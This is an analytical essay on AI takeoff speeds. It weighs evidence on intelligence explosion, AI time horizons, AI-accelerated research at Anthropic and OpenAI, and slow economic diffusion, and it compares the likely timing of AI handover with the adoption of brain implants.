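The simplest measure of the transition's speed is calendar time. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from little influence on the world to an overwhelming amount. According to AI Impacts' summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Whether the transition looks gradual also depends on when one starts counting. Veitas and Weinbaum start with the first tools, two and a half million years ago, and on that scale nearly any change is part of a gradual process. Their term "intelligence expansion" covers both slow development and sudden explosions.

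Another measure compares the speed of a change with the time institutions need to respond. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while still debating the draft. A change spread over five years would seem gradual to a firm that can reorganise in one year, but abrupt to a parliament that needs three to pass a law. The pace premise depends on this measure because it requires the steps to come slowly enough for human choices to direct the transition.

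In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would require the world economy to grow faster than it ever has, since doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. Christiano's list of past doublings in *Hyperbolic growth* begins with one that took a thousand years. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975, and output has since taken more than 20 years to double.

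The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how a change can pass Christiano's test and still surprise people. Suppose AI can do any work a human can, and its output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the previous year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | | 1% |
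| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 24% | 26% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% | 50% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% | 74% |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test and a moderate one by Bostrom's. But if a government proposed a law in year 2, when AI produced about a tenth of all output, and took three years to enact it, AI would be producing three-quarters of output when the law came into force.

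The transition can also be abrupt when measured by ability but gradual when measured by output. If an AI system surpassed every living scientist next month, output might hardly change until somebody had tested and built what the system designed.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

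His argument also depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner. This doesn't follow from machines being able to improve machines, because the remaining improvements might be harder to find.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the modern debate to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Hanson expected a gradual transition like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent things and build on one another's work. Yudkowsky compared AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction died away as long as each splitting atom caused, on average, fewer than one other to split. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. The team had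 added layers steadily, but the reaction started growing only once the average passed one.

AI research may have a similar threshold. Let r be the number of times AI's ability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 0.5, for example, researchers have to do four times as much research in total to double AI's ability. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in step with ability. Each doubling of ability then multiplies the speed of progress by

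2^(1 − 1/r).

If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Because the times keep shrinking, any number of doublings would fit within 41 months, unless a physical limit stopped them first. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months, and the explosion never happens. Fisher and Severini describe the same three possibilities by comparing innovations with bottlenecks. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024 and got values above and below 1, with wide margins of error.

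The calculation also leaves out the time computers take to run experiments. A thousand AI researchers who think in seconds would still have to wait for an experiment that takes three months to run, unless they learned to get the same answer from a smaller one.

Christiano's main argument for a slow takeoff is that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an AI system that is brilliant at improving AI, somebody will have built one that is fairly good at it, and that system will already have changed the world. This is a strong argument against a sudden jump from a world like today's, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that people will have time to respond, because the fairly good system might come only a year before the brilliant one.

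So far the evidence on jumps supports Christiano. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that AI might manage eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025, but progress that year was only perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate. Companies had trained several models on a much larger scale than GPT-4, and none produced a very large jump.

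Forecasters have expected runaway growth before. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal production. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### How long a task AI can do

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50 per cent time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. The time horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is roughly eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

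METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they were no longer adequate for testing the best models. A model that fails half the time is also no use for many jobs. At 80 per cent reliability, the same model's horizon was only about four hours.

Equal multiples of task length also aren't equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's curve look more impressive than it was, but not the later part, because the newest models are far beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with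 length.

METR published an updated version of its time horizon plot in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when they had to use judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

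Companies can train AI intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training it to choose research directions is harder, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was right. Good's argument depends on machines that can do both. If AI's judgement improves much more slowly than its coding, people will remain the slowest part of the loop and will limit its speed.

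### Research inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They are evidence that one company is handing research over to AI. But they don't measure how much faster the research went, because the 26 per cent might be work that was never slowing the researchers down.

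Anthropic's August risk report was more cautious about speed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

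Newer evidence has largely superseded the August statement. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined data on models the company hadn't released. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

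The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

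These numbers warrant caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every company's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less specialised for tests than other companies'. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

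Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, as saying that publishing it would have shown others how to go faster. His explanation is reasonable, but he also has a commercial interest in keeping the evidence secret.

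In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company need not be moving 12 times as fast. One reason, given in a discussion of a post by Kwa, who works at METR, is that a team that can produce code with little effort can test many more product ideas but may find good ones only about as often as before.

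The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a simple extrapolation, METR's findings suggest fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without people, could be less than a year away. He acknowledges that someone looking only at publicly available models could see a single jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

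A doubling of pace shows that the loop exists, but not that progress will keep accelerating. Progress should speed up when AI first joins human researchers, whether r is above or below 1. If r is above 1, the pace then keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work, and if it is below 1, progress slows again as the remaining problems become harder. One year of data from one company is not enough to tell which will happen.

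OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the index, puts the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models. One of them thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

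### Tests and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the best data on how AI performs in real work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

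By October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could manage as reliably as in March had more than doubled in seven months. However, OpenAI notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a much less dramatic conclusion from the same company's data. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he estimates that the longest tasks on which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmark scores are 41 times too long for Google and 33 for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, so the gap was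 widening.

Some gap was inevitable, because METR bases its task lengths on skilled programmers who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. A researcher's request to an agent is also vaguer than a test question. But a tenfold difference in speed explains only part of a 33- or 41-fold gap.

The same data can support both rapid and slow growth because the two findings are about different levels of reliability. An agent can learn to complete many more long tasks occasionally while still making mistakes on short ones. Occasional success may be enough for research, because a researcher can run 16 agents and keep the one result that works, but a hospital pharmacy needs every answer to be right.

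Naam also questions how much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI. He says part of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

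Epoch AI also tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

### The argument from slow diffusion

Even if AI's abilities grow explosively, people might adopt it slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate processes with different speeds. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because adoption can only go as fast as people, organisations and laws can change.

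Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. They gained little until they rebuilt their factories, gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order the work required, which took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults said they used generative AI, but their use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

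In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that use AI rose steadily from about 18 to about 22 per cent over eight months, according to figures available in August 2026. If the share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 per cent, that rate implies it will reach 90 per cent in about nine years. The ceiling and the shape of the curve are assumptions, and Modis's forecast for the internet went wrong because he put the ceiling too low. The survey figure also doesn't distinguish light use from heavy use, so a bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as an insurer that uses AI to settle claims.

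Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of firms using it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's had. Still, such rapid growth in spending suggests that customers are using AI for more than small tasks such as writing slogans.

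Chips and electricity set another limit. A company that doubled its largest data centre every year, starting from one gigawatt, would need 32 gigawatts after five years, roughly as much as New York State uses at its summer peak. Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories all take years to build. METR saw no evidence of important bottlenecks in chips, data or methods that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

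A chip shortage may slow the use of AI more than it slows the invention of better AI. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth. Very few jobs pay close to that much. Until prices fall, firms will use agents on this scale only where the results are extremely valuable, such as in AI research. AI research could therefore speed up long before ordinary office work changes much.

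### AI that helps to install itself

The natural reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may be able to do much of its own deployment, whereas electric motors couldn't rebuild factories. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued that earlier systems took a lot of tedious work to fit into a business, but that one that could act as a remote worker would be much easier to adopt. A firm would give it an email account and some instructions, as it would any new employee.

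Suppose a hospital wants software to manage its appointments. Engineers might spend a year connecting the software to old records and writing rules for unusual cases. An AI agent could read the manuals, write the connections and test them overnight. It could then answer staff questions about the new system at any hour. But the hospital's lawyers would still have to decide who was liable for a missed cancer appointment, and its board would have to approve the change, perhaps only after seeing a year of safe results from another hospital.

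AI can remove much of the technical delay while leaving the delays that people want. How long those last depends on competition. A hospital has few rivals and strict regulators, so it can adopt AI slowly. In an industry that anyone can enter, a new firm that used AI from the start wouldn't have to persuade an existing workforce to change. It could take customers from older firms, much as new factories designed around electric motors could overtake factories that ran on belts.

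Economic growth may also become self-reinforcing. Open Philanthropy notes that until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, which led to more people, who had more ideas. Growth sped up over the centuries as a result. This loop weakened when richer families chose to have fewer children. If AI systems can have the ideas, output can pay for more AI systems without people choosing to have more children. Many standard economic models then predict explosive growth, as long as machines can replace human labour very thoroughly. If some essential work still needs people, growth will be slower.

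### The two routes compared

If AI's time horizon continued to double every four months from 16 hours, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours after about seven doublings (2,000 / 16 = 125 ≈ 2⁷), or 28 months. Counting from March 2026, that would be the middle of 2028.

The next table shows how the result depends on the starting point and the doubling time. The lower row uses Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI, so it also requires AI to be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 50.

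| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 2.3 years | 4.1 years | 7.0 years |
| 16 minutes, at 80% success | 4.3 years | 7.5 years | 12.9 years |

If the horizon doubles every four months, starting with tasks one-sixtieth as long adds only two years. Slower doubling makes a larger difference, so Naam's finding that real-world horizons are growing slowly matters more than his finding that they are short.

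These calculations shouldn't be taken literally. If the horizon doubled every four months for nine years, AI would be doing tasks that take one person about a million years, which hardly means anything. Tasks that take a person a year of work also involve the kind of judgement where progress has been slower.

Implants can't improve nearly this fast. Neuralink won permission for a pivotal trial almost three years after its first operation. If the trial and the regulator's review took another three years, paralysed patients could buy the device at the end of 2029. If companies then needed five more years to show that an implant was safe and useful for healthy people, the first healthy customers would have one around 2035. The first cochlear implants took longer. Surgeons experimented with them for more than two decades before American regulators approved one.

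Faster engineering would speed up the transition only a little. AI might design a better electrode in an afternoon, but doctors would need five years to learn whether it kept working that long in a brain.

Handover to AI can stay ahead of the adoption of brain implants without an intelligence explosion. More than a fifth of American firms already use AI, while no company sells a brain implant to healthy people. Even at the slow rate the Census figures suggest, nearly all firms would be using AI by about the time the first healthy customers could buy an implant.

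If handover happens long before conversion, the phases will not follow the order that many writers expect. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers as the machines improve, so that human and machine intelligence grow together. Matthews describes a similar order in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which moves from implants connected to the internet to minds that run entirely as software. With an early handover, people will instead choose whether to convert when machines already do most of the research, run many of the firms and advise the regulators who approve implants.

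The middle phases might also disappear. If AI made whole brain emulation possible before anyone had perfected a memory implant, a person with an unaltered brain might have to choose between staying as she was and becoming software. The arguments about replacing a brain one piece at a time would then be about an option that nobody was offering. People may well be more reluctant to make one large change than many small ones, as the experiments on Nozick's machine suggest. An abrupt transition could therefore make conversion rarer, at least among people who weren't dying.

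### What to watch for

The clearest sign of an abrupt path would be a second doubling in the pace of AI research without a matching rise in spending. If METR returned to Anthropic in a year and found research there going four times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI, it would be much harder to believe that r was below 1. If the pace had instead fallen back towards its old level, that would suggest that the first speedup had used up the easy gains.

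Judgement is just as important. If METR's staff began to adopt tests that AI had designed, or if OpenAI's researchers said that AI had supplied the main ideas behind a new model, people would no longer be the obvious limit on the loop. It would also favour the abrupt view if Naam's measure, the 80 per cent horizon in real work, grew from minutes to days within two years. A horizon that stayed under an hour would favour Naam's view.

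What firms let AI do is more informative about diffusion than how many firms use it. If the number of decisions that no person approves rose rapidly, that would show that the delays people choose were disappearing too. World output will probably give a later signal. It usually grows by about 3 per cent a year, and growth last reached 6 per cent in 2021, when economies were recovering from the pandemic. In the example of AI output tripling every year, growth reaches 6 per cent only three years before machines produce as much as people do.

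The earliest signs will appear inside a few companies, which decide what to publish. OpenAI says that governments should require AI companies to track and report evidence of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, and by then AI's time horizon could have doubled again.
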